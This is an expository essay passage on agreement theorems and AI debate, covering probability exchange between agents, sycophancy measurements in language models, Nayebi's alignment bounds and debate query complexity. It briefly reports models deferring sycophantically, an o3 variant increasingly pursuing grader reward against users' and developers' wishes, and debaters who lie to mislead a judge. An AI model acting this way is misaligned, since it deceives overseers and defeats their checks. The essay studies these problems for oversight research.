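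In their *chained-parity task*, nature draws K independent fair bits b₁, b₂, …, each +1 or −1. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob sees the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits. There are two possible actions, 1 and 0, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

p* = 1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K,

where the weights αⱼ are positive and add up to less than 1/2.

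Alice starts with 1/2 + α₁b₁. She leaves out the later products because they all contain b₂, which she cannot see and which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Bob infers b₁ from her number, multiplies it by b₂ to get S₂, and adds α₂S₂ to her estimate. Alice infers S₂ from his reply and adds α₃S₃. Each message adds one term, as in Aaronson's slow example, and after K messages the estimate is exactly p*. This works only if the weights let each estimate reveal all the products behind it.

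If the agents exchange only the action they prefer, Alice recommends 1 if b₁ = +1 and 0 otherwise. Bob's estimate is then 1/2 + b₁(α₁ + α₂b₂). When α₁ is larger than α₂, the expression in brackets is positive for both values of b₂, so Bob recommends the same action as Alice. She learns nothing about b₂ from his reply, so both repeat their recommendations. They agree immediately on an action that depends only on the first bit.

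Shi and colleagues give a three-bit case with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If b₁ = +1, the conversations are as follows:

| b₂, b₃ | Alice's first estimate | Bob's reply | Alice's second estimate | Best action | Action when they exchange only actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

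The case b₁ = −1 is symmetric, so agents who exchange only actions choose the worse action a quarter of the time. In those cases the better action is right 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, so the agents' overall accuracy falls only from 72.5% to 70%.

Part of the advantage comes from message length, since a recommendation here is one bit and an exact probability can carry many bits. With weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, probabilities rounded to two decimal places can distinguish only the first six products. But the terms that rounding hides add up to less than 0.01, so the agents lose little.

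Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a 30-bit version with five rounds. The transformers' squared error fell as the theory predicts when they exchanged probabilities but stopped falling, also as predicted, when they exchanged actions.

### Overconfidence and deference

The chained-parity result assumes that Bob reports his estimate exactly. Language models tend to distort their reports in two ways. They may be over- or underconfident, and they may be *sycophantic*, which here means that they move too far towards what the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues model both. If Bob's correct estimate is p and Alice has just announced q, his report is

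1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2).

An accurate speaker has c = 1 and λ = 0. A c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means Alice's number influences his report more than it should.

In the third row of the table, Alice says 0.70 and Bob should reply 0.55. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.9, he says 0.72 instead. Alice knows that an accurate Bob could say only 0.55 or 0.85. If she takes the nearer one, 0.85, she concludes that b₂ = +1 and raises her estimate to 0.95. She is then nearly certain about action 1, although the correct estimate, 0.45, weakly favors action 0.

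Someone with a record of earlier conversations could correct this. On days when Alice said 0.70 and Bob replied 0.72, action 1 was right 55% of the time, so 0.72 should be corrected to 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from the last two reports recovers the ideal estimate for any λ and any positive c. If c = 0, Bob's report depends only on Alice's, and no correction can recover what he knew.

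Several studies have measured how far models defer to others. *BASIL* (2025) compares the probability a model gives for an abstract case with the probabilities it gives when a third party or the user holds a belief about the case. It measures the errors against Bayes' rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than rational inference justifies.

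Deference is difficult to remove without also making models ignore good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer and was correct half of the time. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore less sycophantic mainly because it rarely changed its answer for anyone. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

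A model in an agreement protocol has to update by the right amount when it receives the other party's estimate, so a model that usually updates too little is no better than one that defers. Correcting the model's reported estimates afterwards avoids this trade-off, because it adjusts the number the other party receives without changing how the model updates.

### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on a task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two agents have to find a path through a maze, and each sees only half of the cells. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models and found that nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

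Shi and colleagues used 6 × 6 mazes with walls in about 30% of the cells and a single correct path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Before each move, the agents exchanged messages for four rounds, and the last speaker's preferred move became the group's move. One wrong move ended the attempt.

Shi and colleagues first trained small transformers on the task, using two million examples. The share of mazes solved rose in every round when the agents exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. In one difficult position, the first agent gave 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. The second agent replied with 89% for down, and the figure reached 99% by the fourth round. When the messages were distorted with the formula above, performance fell from round to round. A correction based on both the current and the previous report restored nearly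 all of the lost performance.

They then gave the task to four OpenAI language models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4), with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes. Compared with exchanging actions, stating probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly and gave similar or worse results for the other three.

For all four models, corrections learned from 100 other mazes at least doubled the success rate of stated probabilities after four rounds. Those mazes contain more than a thousand moves with known answers, far less data than the trillions of conversations in the worst-case theorem.

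The doubling is less impressive than it sounds. A path from corner to corner has at least ten moves, all of which must be right, so if errors are independent, a 7% relative increase in the accuracy of each move is enough to double the success rate.

Much of the gain may also have nothing to do with communication. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a simple rule that ignores the partner and replaces a model's report with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favours up or left. This rule did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The learned correction also receives both agents' reports, so it may do some of the combining that the models should do themselves.

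Measured calibration improved in all four models, but this is weak evidence about the cause. The measure groups moves into cells by both agents' reported probabilities, and there are only a few hundred moves for a very large number of possible cells. Many cells may contain only one move, and in those cells the measure is just the size of the error.

Shi and colleagues also estimated probabilities by asking the model the same question ten times for each message and counting the answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, these *sampled probabilities* worked better than stated ones and about as well as corrected ones. For GPT-5.4-nano, they were no better than stated ones, because the model tended to repeat the same answer even when it was wrong. More samples would not correct this bias. The learned correction needs only one response per message.

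Longer messages did not help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response instead of a few numbers. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% when given the entire map, and each agent could have given its partner everything it needed by describing its 18 visible cells in a single message.

The test put free text at a disadvantage in some respects, because each agent saw only its partner's latest response and was prompted to "hurry up". In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, agents had up to 50 turns and could read the whole dialogue, and the stronger models often made good progress. Even so, two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because one gave each cell's row first and the other gave the column first.

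## Agents that start from different priors

Alice and Bob have no private evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow, but Alice's prior for rain is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8. Alice says "0.2", Bob says "0.8", and they can repeat these numbers forever without agreeing.

Alice and Bob keep disagreeing, though neither is stubborn, because their messages don't rule out any state. Alice, for example, would say "0.2" whether or not it was going to rain. Two calibrated predictors could not keep disagreeing like this over many days, because the record would show that at least one of them was wrong about how often it rains, but Bayesians in a single conversation have no such record.

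Aaronson's proof relies on the average squared estimate never falling from one message to the next. A common prior guarantees this because Bob's reply then equals, on average, the estimate Alice has just announced. The proof fails in this example because Alice always announces 0.2 and Bob always replies 0.8, so the squared estimate alternates between 0.04 and 0.64. Both know in advance that Bob's number will be 0.6 above Alice's.

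### What further evidence can do

Evidence can bring Alice's and Bob's estimates closer even when talking cannot, provided they agree on how strongly it favors rain. Alice's odds on rain are 1 to 4 and Bob's are 4 to 1, so his are 16 times hers. If they see a forecast that both think is 34 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by 34. Alice's probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.89, and Bob's rises from 0.8 to 0.99. His odds are still 16 times hers, but their probabilities are now within 0.1 of each other.

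If two agents' prior odds differ by a factor of R, and they see the same evidence and interpret it the same way, their estimates can be at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1) apart. For priors of 0.2 and 0.8, this limit is 0.6. For priors of 0.45 and 0.55 it is 0.1, so agents who want to agree within 0.1 can ignore a difference that small, as long as they share all their evidence.

People with different priors often interpret evidence differently, however. The forum post *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* takes an example from E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, in which a Mr N goes on television to announce that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers all believe that Mr N would certainly say so if it were true. They differ on how likely he is to say so if the drug is safe:

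| Viewer | Probability that the drug is safe, before | Chance of the announcement if the drug is safe | Probability that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mr B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Mr C | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Mr A and Mr C agreed before the broadcast but disagreed sharply after it, although both saw the same thing and followed Bayes' rule. A judge in a debate also starts with some opinion of the speakers, and a single argument can likewise make two reasonable judges disagree.

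### Whether different priors can be rational

Probability theory specifies how an agent should update its prior but not which prior to start with, so many Bayesians see nothing wrong with Alice's 0.2 or Bob's 0.8. But Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that agents should also have beliefs about where their priors came from, and that these beliefs limit how far the priors can differ.

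Suppose Alice has no opinion about rain yet, and thinks a coin flip will give her a prior of either 0.2 or 0.8 and give Bob the other. The coin has nothing to do with the weather, so its result should not affect her view of rain, and she cannot endorse whichever prior she gets. To endorse either one, she must believe that she would receive 0.8 only in circumstances where rain is more likely. Bob must believe the same about his own prior. These beliefs conflict, because if Alice has 0.2 and Bob has 0.8, the same circumstances would have to make rain both unlikely and likely.

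Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They cannot attribute the disagreement to their genes, because ordinary inheritance works the same way for both and has no connection with the size of the universe. Each has to think that his own prior is connected to the truth in a way that the other's is not.

Agents who accept this argument can still disagree, but "we just have different priors" no longer fully explains why, because they must also disagree about the origin of those priors. An agent can ignore the argument if it refuses to consider what it would have believed before it had a prior.

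Cowen and Hanson apply this to ordinary people in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They suggest that typical disagreements persist because each person has a prior belief that he or she reasons better than others. People criticise this attitude in everyone else, so Cowen and Hanson argue that most disagreements are dishonest by the disputants' own standards.

Aaronson instead concludes that the assumption to drop is the common prior. His theorems rule out one popular excuse for disagreement, that honest people lack the time to talk everything through. Both positions are compatible with the mathematics. If people disagree after long conversations, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails for them, but the theorem doesn't identify which.

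### A shared prior that is wrong

Aaronson also leaves open what happens if the agents share a prior that does not match reality. His bound gives a partial answer. Suppose no state is more than c times as likely in reality as it is under the prior. Then an event with probability δ/c under the prior has a real probability of at most δ. The agents can therefore aim for the stricter tolerance δ/c, which raises the limit on messages from 1/(δε²) to c/(δε²). For ε = δ = 0.1 and c = 100, the limit rises from 1,000 messages to 100,000.

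A moderately wrong prior lengthens the time needed to guarantee agreement, and a prior that assigns zero probability to something that happens removes the guarantee. Much smaller errors in the prior reduce accuracy. If two code reviewers both start out 99% sure that programs of a certain kind are safe, but only half are, they may agree at once and be wrong half the time.

### Nayebi's bounds

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025; revised version at AAAI 2026), Nayebi tries to bound the length of the conversation without assuming a common prior. There are N agents, some of them human, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective between 0 and 1, such as how harmless a response is. The agents succeed if, on every task, every two agents' estimates of the objective are within ε of each other, except with probability δ.

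The prior distance ν measures how far apart two agents' priors are. For agents with one prior each, it is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between their probabilities. Alice and Bob differ by 0.6 on rain and by 0.6 on no rain, so their prior distance is 1.2.

According to Nayebi, agreement takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, which they then adopt. The second is the cost of running Aaronson's protocol from there.

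The D comes from the number of times the agents' partitions can split. An agent's partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so N agents' partitions can split fewer than ND times in all. If some partition splits at least once in every N or so messages, the splitting ends after about N²D messages.

Nayebi also proves three lower bounds on communication. Besides the one for all protocols, there is a slightly larger one for protocols that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were, and a much larger one for protocols in which messages change beliefs gradually. For two agents, one task, D = 2²⁰ (about a million states) and ε = δ = 0.1, the formulas give the following figures, leaving out constant factors:

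| Part of the result | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, reaching a common prior | MN²D | 4.2 million messages |
| Upper bound, agreeing after that | M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) | 1.3 million messages |
| Lower bound, any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) | 13 bits |
| Lower bound, protocols that do not drive beliefs apart, with ν = 1 | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 17 bits |
| Lower bound, gradual protocols with ν = 1 | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | 4.2 million bits |

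The D term is already the larger part of the upper bound, and the comparison understates how much larger it is, because Nayebi's second term allows for the worst possible network of agents and squares δ, whereas Aaronson's bound does not square it. With Aaronson's exponent, the same derivation gives M²N⁵/(ε²δ), or 32,000 messages. Two agents who talk directly need at most 1,000.

A million states is also very little knowledge, since twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish them. With thirty facts, the first term passes four billion. Aaronson's bound did not depend on how much the agents know, which was its best feature, but the bound without a common prior does. The new bound is not much use as a plan either, because an agent who knew all twenty facts could state them in twenty bits.

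The lower bound for all protocols is small. Three agents who must agree within 0.01 on 1,000 objectives need at least on the order of 60,000 bits, which is less than 8 kilobytes. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. That conclusion holds only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if there is a separate one for each state of the world.

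The bound for gradual protocols is the only one of the three that contains D, and it has strict conditions. A message of b bits may change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a factor βᵇ, for some fixed β. Nayebi defends this as a realistic description of how agents update, but it means that no message can rule out a state, whereas ordinary announcements of estimates or laboratory results routinely do. The agents must also reach a common prior by one particular method, and their partitions must link the states in a single chain. Nayebi notes that an altered version of the three-word protocol ("high", "medium", "low") satisfies the limit on messages, though agents who are free to describe their evidence need not keep to it.

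### The cost for bounded agents

Nayebi adapts Aaronson's trees of samples to agents with limited computation. For N agents and D states, the time needed to find a common prior then grows as B^(N²D), ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. B is at least 400 when ε = 0.1, so for two agents and a million states, B^(N²D) has more than ten million digits.

The second stage is also infeasible. For two agents who already have a common prior and only need to be within 1/2 of each other half the time, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's figure for two agents at those tolerances has about 11,000 digits. Much of the difference is because Nayebi's formula must also hold for large groups in badly connected networks.

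Nayebi adds a lower bound for sampling-based methods. If two priors differ only on a state with probability about ν, an agent needs on the order of 1/ν samples before it is likely to see that state. When ν is exponentially small, the agent will in practice never see it. Nayebi infers from this that "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on the measured objective while failing at what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces.

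This seems too strong. A difference of one part in a trillion between two priors changes an average on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most that much, so the agents could ignore it and still agree by Nayebi's definition. The rare state matters if it is a catastrophe, but then the average over all states is a poor thing to agree on. Nayebi's advice to concentrate testing on the situations where failure would be most dangerous is sensible even without the theorem.

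### Testing the framework on the opening example

The upper bound depends on a lemma. It states that until the agents agree, some agent's partition must split within a number of messages proportional to the size of the network. Nayebi argues that if two agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message, which will split a partition.

Alice and Bob are a counterexample. They disagree by 0.6, but neither is ever surprised, because each knows the other's prior and correctly predicts every number the other sends. Each considers both states possible at the start and after any number of messages. With two agents and two states, N²D is 8, but Alice and Bob are no closer after 8 messages, and sending more doesn't help.

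The algorithm fails at the same point. After each round, a subroutine looks for a common prior that would explain everyone's current beliefs, and if it finds none, the agents talk for another round. A common prior for Alice and Bob would have to give rain a probability of both 0.2 and 0.8. The subroutine therefore reports that the problem is infeasible, the agents repeat themselves, and the loop never ends.

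Agents with different priors can also remain in disagreement when they have evidence. Suppose that Alice sees a bit x, Bob sees a bit y, and they want to know whether the bits differ. Under Alice's prior, the bits match 80% of the time, and under Bob's, 20%. Whichever bits they see, Alice puts the chance of a difference at 0.2 and Bob puts it at 0.8, so exchanging these estimates doesn't bring them any closer. No common prior explains their beliefs, even though their two bits together determine the answer. If each told the other which bit it had seen, they would agree after two messages of one bit each.

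The lemma is true for agents with a common prior, because Aumann's theorem makes their estimates equal once announcements stop splitting partitions. Without a common prior, the theorem does not apply. The counting argument still proves that after about N²D messages, the partitions stop splitting and everybody's estimate is common knowledge, but the estimates may differ.

This gap is in both the full proofs Nayebi posted in 2025 and the conference version. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi still described the first stage as exchanging messages until the agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive where Nayebi posted the paper in November 2025, lists no correction or comment, and there seems to be no published reply elsewhere.

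An extra assumption could repair the theorem, for example that the agents keep receiving evidence until they know the state. The agents could also agree on a compromise prior, such as 0.5 for rain, but this would be a negotiated settlement, since neither has learned anything that supports 0.5. Without a change like one of these, the upper bound does not hold, and for some pairs of priors no finite number of messages is enough. The lower bound for all protocols does not depend on the lemma.

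### Whether debate is a kind of agreement

Nayebi says the framework generalises earlier approaches to alignment, including debate. But its definition of success does not fit debate, because it requires every pair of agents, including the two debaters, to agree.

Suppose two copies of a model debate whether a proof is correct, and both know that line 40 has an error. Their estimates match before the debate begins, when the judge still knows nothing. But their statements in the debate will never agree, because one copy gains by defending the proof to the end. The judge can still reach the right verdict by looking at line 40.

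Counting only the judge and the honest debater as agents does not help, because the judge also hears the dishonest debater's messages, and the framework assumes that each message is the sender's real estimate. Nayebi acknowledges that the model excludes strategic misreporting, and suggests that misreporting can only make alignment harder. That may be so, but a bound on how long three agents need to share their estimates does not limit how long a judge needs to pick the better argument.

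Different priors can also change a debate's verdict. In the rain question, suppose one debater argues each side and neither has evidence that the judge can check. A judge whose prior for rain is 0.2 will pick "no rain" unless swayed by the debaters' confidence alone. In the same debate, a judge with a prior of 0.8 will pick "rain". Debate can overcome a judge's prior only through evidence and steps of argument that the judge accepts, so on questions that offer neither, the choice of judge decides the verdict.

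### Whether language models share a prior

Copies of one language model seem well suited to the assumption of a common prior. They have the same weights, so they assign the same probabilities when given the same input. If a developer gives one copy the first half of a case file and another copy the second half, the setup closely resembles Aumann's, in which agents share a prior but see different evidence. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

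Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that this resemblance is misleading. A model's weights, not its training data, correspond to a prior. Two models trained on identical text end up with different weights if their random starting points or later fine-tuning differ, so distinct models never have exactly the same prior. Even a single model may lack a consistent prior, because it may not give matching answers to "is this true?" and "is the opposite false?" as a Bayesian would.

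Konigsberg goes further and denies that language models have beliefs at all. A model may write "the probability of rain is 70%" because those words are a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. Disagreement between two models is then "pseudo-disagreement", from which an observer can learn about the models but not about the world.

Suppose model A is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, model B is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. A is then right 97% of the time when B gives the same answer, but only 69% of the time when B gives a different one. An observer who learns that they differ should therefore lower their confidence in A's answer from 90% to 69%, whether or not either model has beliefs.

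Konigsberg also says that different training data is not private information in Aumann's sense, because it changes how a model responds and is not an observation about the question. But a model that has learned from recent medical journals has, in effect, seen evidence that an older model has not. The argument works better for differences in random seeds, which have no connection with the world. By Hanson's reasoning, a model that knew its estimate of 0.2 and another model's 0.8 came from different seeds would have no reason to prefer its own.

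### Tests of coherent updating

Even a model with a stable prior must update correctly on new evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave models evidence about competing hypotheses and compared the changes in their probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem requires. They tested models from five families before any fine-tuning, and the larger and more capable models made updates more consistent with the theorem.

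In *Martingale Score*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that reason at length change their minds as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind, which is the property behind Aaronson's random walk. The researchers asked models about future events, contested value questions and the quality of academic papers, and checked whether a model's current estimate predicted how that estimate would later change. It often did, and models that initially leaned towards an answer tended to lean further towards it, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

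If entrenchment makes each reply tend to be more extreme than the estimate before it, and the changes average out to zero, the average squared estimate rises even faster than in Aaronson's proof. It still cannot exceed 1, so the limit on the number of messages still holds. But a rise in the average square no longer means that the error has fallen, so two entrenched models could agree within that limit and be very confident without having become more accurate. If the models are too cautious instead, the average square can fall, and the conversation may never have to end.

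Models also differ in how far one message moves them. The same message would move the two Claude models in Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy experiments by very different amounts, much as the broadcast moved Mr A and Mr C.

### Correlated errors

Models with similar priors should make similar mistakes, and large language models do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had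 different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In their experiments, language models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Such correlations weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time.

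Models can make correlated errors without having a common prior in Aumann's sense. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead almost any reasoner, and some benchmarks have mistakes in the answer key, so the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Two models can also share a misconception but update differently on new evidence. The measurements show that models resemble one another most clearly where they are wrong, which is the situation in Aaronson's open question about a shared prior that does not match reality.

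Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness, but more severely. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) argue, without measurements, that when a model checks its own answer or takes a vote among several attempts, all the attempts come from closely related distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model rather than the world. This applies directly to debates between copies, because neither copy has any reason to point out to the judge a mistake that both make.

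## Debaters who may lie and the number of bits the judge must read

In the two-bit example, Alice sees x, Bob sees y, and both want to estimate (2x + y)/3. Suppose Alice wants the final number to be high, so she announces 5/6 whatever x is. If Bob trusts her, he concludes that x = 1. If he expects the lie, he ignores her and relies on his own bit:

| x, y | True value | Bob's estimate if he trusts Alice | Bob's estimate if he expects the lie |
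|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A trusting Bob is off by 2/3 whenever x = 0. His expected squared error is 0.22, which is worse than the 0.14 of someone with no evidence who always guesses 1/2. A suspicious Bob has an expected squared error of 0.11, the same as if Alice had said nothing.

If x = 0 and y = 1 and Bob believes Alice's lie, he replies "1". Alice can then say "1" too, and a judge who records the last number gets 1 when the answer is 1/3. The judge can't detect the lie from the transcript, because an honest conversation produces the same three numbers when both bits are 1.

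Aaronson's proof uses honesty in one step. If Alice is honest, f averages a over all the states in which she would announce a. If she instead says 5/6 in all four states, f averages only 1/2 over them. The average squared estimate, which should never fall, then drops from 25/36 for her announcement to 10/36 for a suspicious Bob's reply, so the limit of 1/(δε²) messages no longer applies. Once Bob has honestly stated his estimate, Alice knows the answer, and their actual estimates stay 1/3 apart in every state however long they talk.

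### Messages that nobody can check

Alice might try lying less often. Suppose that when x = 0 she says "5/6" only half the time and otherwise truthfully says "1/6". When Charlie, the outside observer, hears "5/6", his estimate moves to 0.61. But Alice would rather his estimate be 0.61 than 1/6, so she has a reason to lie every time x = 0, and if she does, Charlie learns nothing from hearing "5/6".

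Economists call messages *cheap talk* if sending them does not in itself help or hurt the speaker and the listener cannot check them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that the ranges can be narrower when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. For example, suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The speaker can credibly convey at most whether the truth is below or above 0.3, and the listener then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, and so has no preference between them. If the speaker wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, no message is credible.

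Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that when the speaker's gain is always the listener's loss, both sides get the same payoffs in every equilibrium as they would if the messages were meaningless. Training can also give a model interests of its own. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as reinforcement learning continued on a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

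Adding a second speaker with the opposite aim does not by itself ensure that the judge learns the truth. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, consider two debaters who care only about the verdict, and a judge whose verdict depends only on their messages and the information the judge already has. If two situations look identical to the judge but have different answers, the debaters face the same contest in both, so there is an equilibrium in which their messages do not depend on the truth. More informative equilibria may also exist, but competition alone does not guarantee that the debaters will reach one.

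Debate theory avoids this problem by giving the judge access to something the debaters cannot change. Suppose the judge may uncover Alice's coin. If she claims that x = 1 when x = 0, an opponent who has also seen the coin can tell the judge to look at it, and Alice loses.

Uncovering one coin is easy, but the answer to a hard question may depend on millions of facts and a long calculation, so the debaters must reduce their whole dispute to something the judge can check quickly.

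### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how many bits the judge must read. The debate is about the value of a fixed function f, which takes an n-bit input x and returns 0 or 1. Both debaters see x and know f. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing messages α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂, … for a fixed number of rounds, k. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each bit based on those already read, and gives a verdict.

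A protocol is valid if the debater with the true answer can always win, whatever the other one writes. When f(x) = 1, for example, this means that

for every α₁ there is a β₁, …, for every αₖ there is a βₖ, such that the verdict is 1.

The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that the judge of a valid protocol must read in the worst case.

To bound this number, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe f as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates that each compute one bit from two others. Any computation of fixed length can be written as a circuit. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path from an input bit to the output. The two bounds come from different debates.

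### Tracing one path through the circuit

The first bound is

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

It applies to circuits of AND and OR gates, with any negations applied directly to the input bits. The debaters start at the output gate and work back towards the input. Alice says the output is 0 and Bob says it is 1.

An AND gate is 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so at an AND gate Alice must point to an input she says is 0. An OR gate is 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1, so at an OR gate Bob must point to an input he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of x, which the judge looks up.

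Take the function (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), with input 1, 0, 0, 1. The true output is 1, but Alice claims 0. She has to choose a side of the AND gate, and choosing the left commits her to x₁ OR x₂ = 0. Bob points to x₁. The judge reads Alice's choice, Bob's choice and x₁, finds that x₁ = 1, and decides for Bob. If Alice had chosen the right, Bob would have won by pointing to x₄.

The debater who is right can always keep defending a true claim. If an AND gate outputs 0, Alice can point to an input that is 0. If an OR gate outputs 0, both its inputs are 0, so whichever one Bob picks is 0. The same holds with the roles reversed when the output is 1. The judge reads one bit for the choice at each gate along the path and one bit of the circuit's input, for a total of depth + 1 bits.

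This method works well for shallow circuits. But many computations consist of long chains in which each step depends on the previous one, and a chain of a billion gates has a depth of a billion.

### Cross-examination

The second bound is

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

It uses *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single error. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads that gate's number, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether the gate's value follows from the inputs. Bob wins if it doesn't, or if he names the output gate and Alice has written 1 there, since that contradicts her claim. Otherwise Alice wins.

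For example, let f be 1 if an odd number of the eight input bits are 1. Seven exclusive-or gates can compute this. The input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which contains five 1s, so the true output is 1. Alice needs the last gate to be 0, so she writes a false value for gate 3 and calculates everything after it correctly from that value:

| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice's value | Does it follow from the inputs as Alice gives them? |
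|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | x₅ = 0, x₆ = 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4 | x₇ = 1, x₈ = 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 (output) | gates 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Bob names gate 3. The judge reads the three bits of that number, Alice's 0 for the gate, and the input bits x₅ = 0 and x₆ = 1. Since the exclusive-or of 0 and 1 is 1, Bob wins after the judge has read six bits.

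Three of Alice's values are wrong, but the judge can catch her only at gate 3. If Bob had named gate 6, the judge would have seen a 1 that follows correctly from Alice's 0 and 1, and Alice would have won. Bob therefore has to find the first error.

If the output is false, there must be at least one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Otherwise, starting from the real bits of x, every value would be true, including the output. If Alice is right and writes the true values, every gate's value follows from its inputs, and Bob has no such gate to name.

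In this small example the judge saves only two bits over reading the whole input. The saving grows for larger computations because naming one of s gates takes only log₂(s) bits, so doubling the number of gates adds just one bit. For a computation of 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the judge reads at most 43 bits: 40 for the gate's number and three for the values.

The exclusive-or of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, shows the difference between the two methods. An AND/OR circuit for it has a depth of 40, so the judge reads 41 bits if the debaters trace a path through the circuit. With cross-examination of the exclusive-or gates, the judge reads only 23 bits, but the transcript grows from 40 bits to more than a million.

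### Which questions need only a logarithmic amount of reading

Cross-examination can also reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose the judge in a debate reads everything and needs a circuit of m gates to reach a verdict. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's whole calculation and Bob names one faulty gate in it. The real judge then has to read only log₂(m) + 3 bits.

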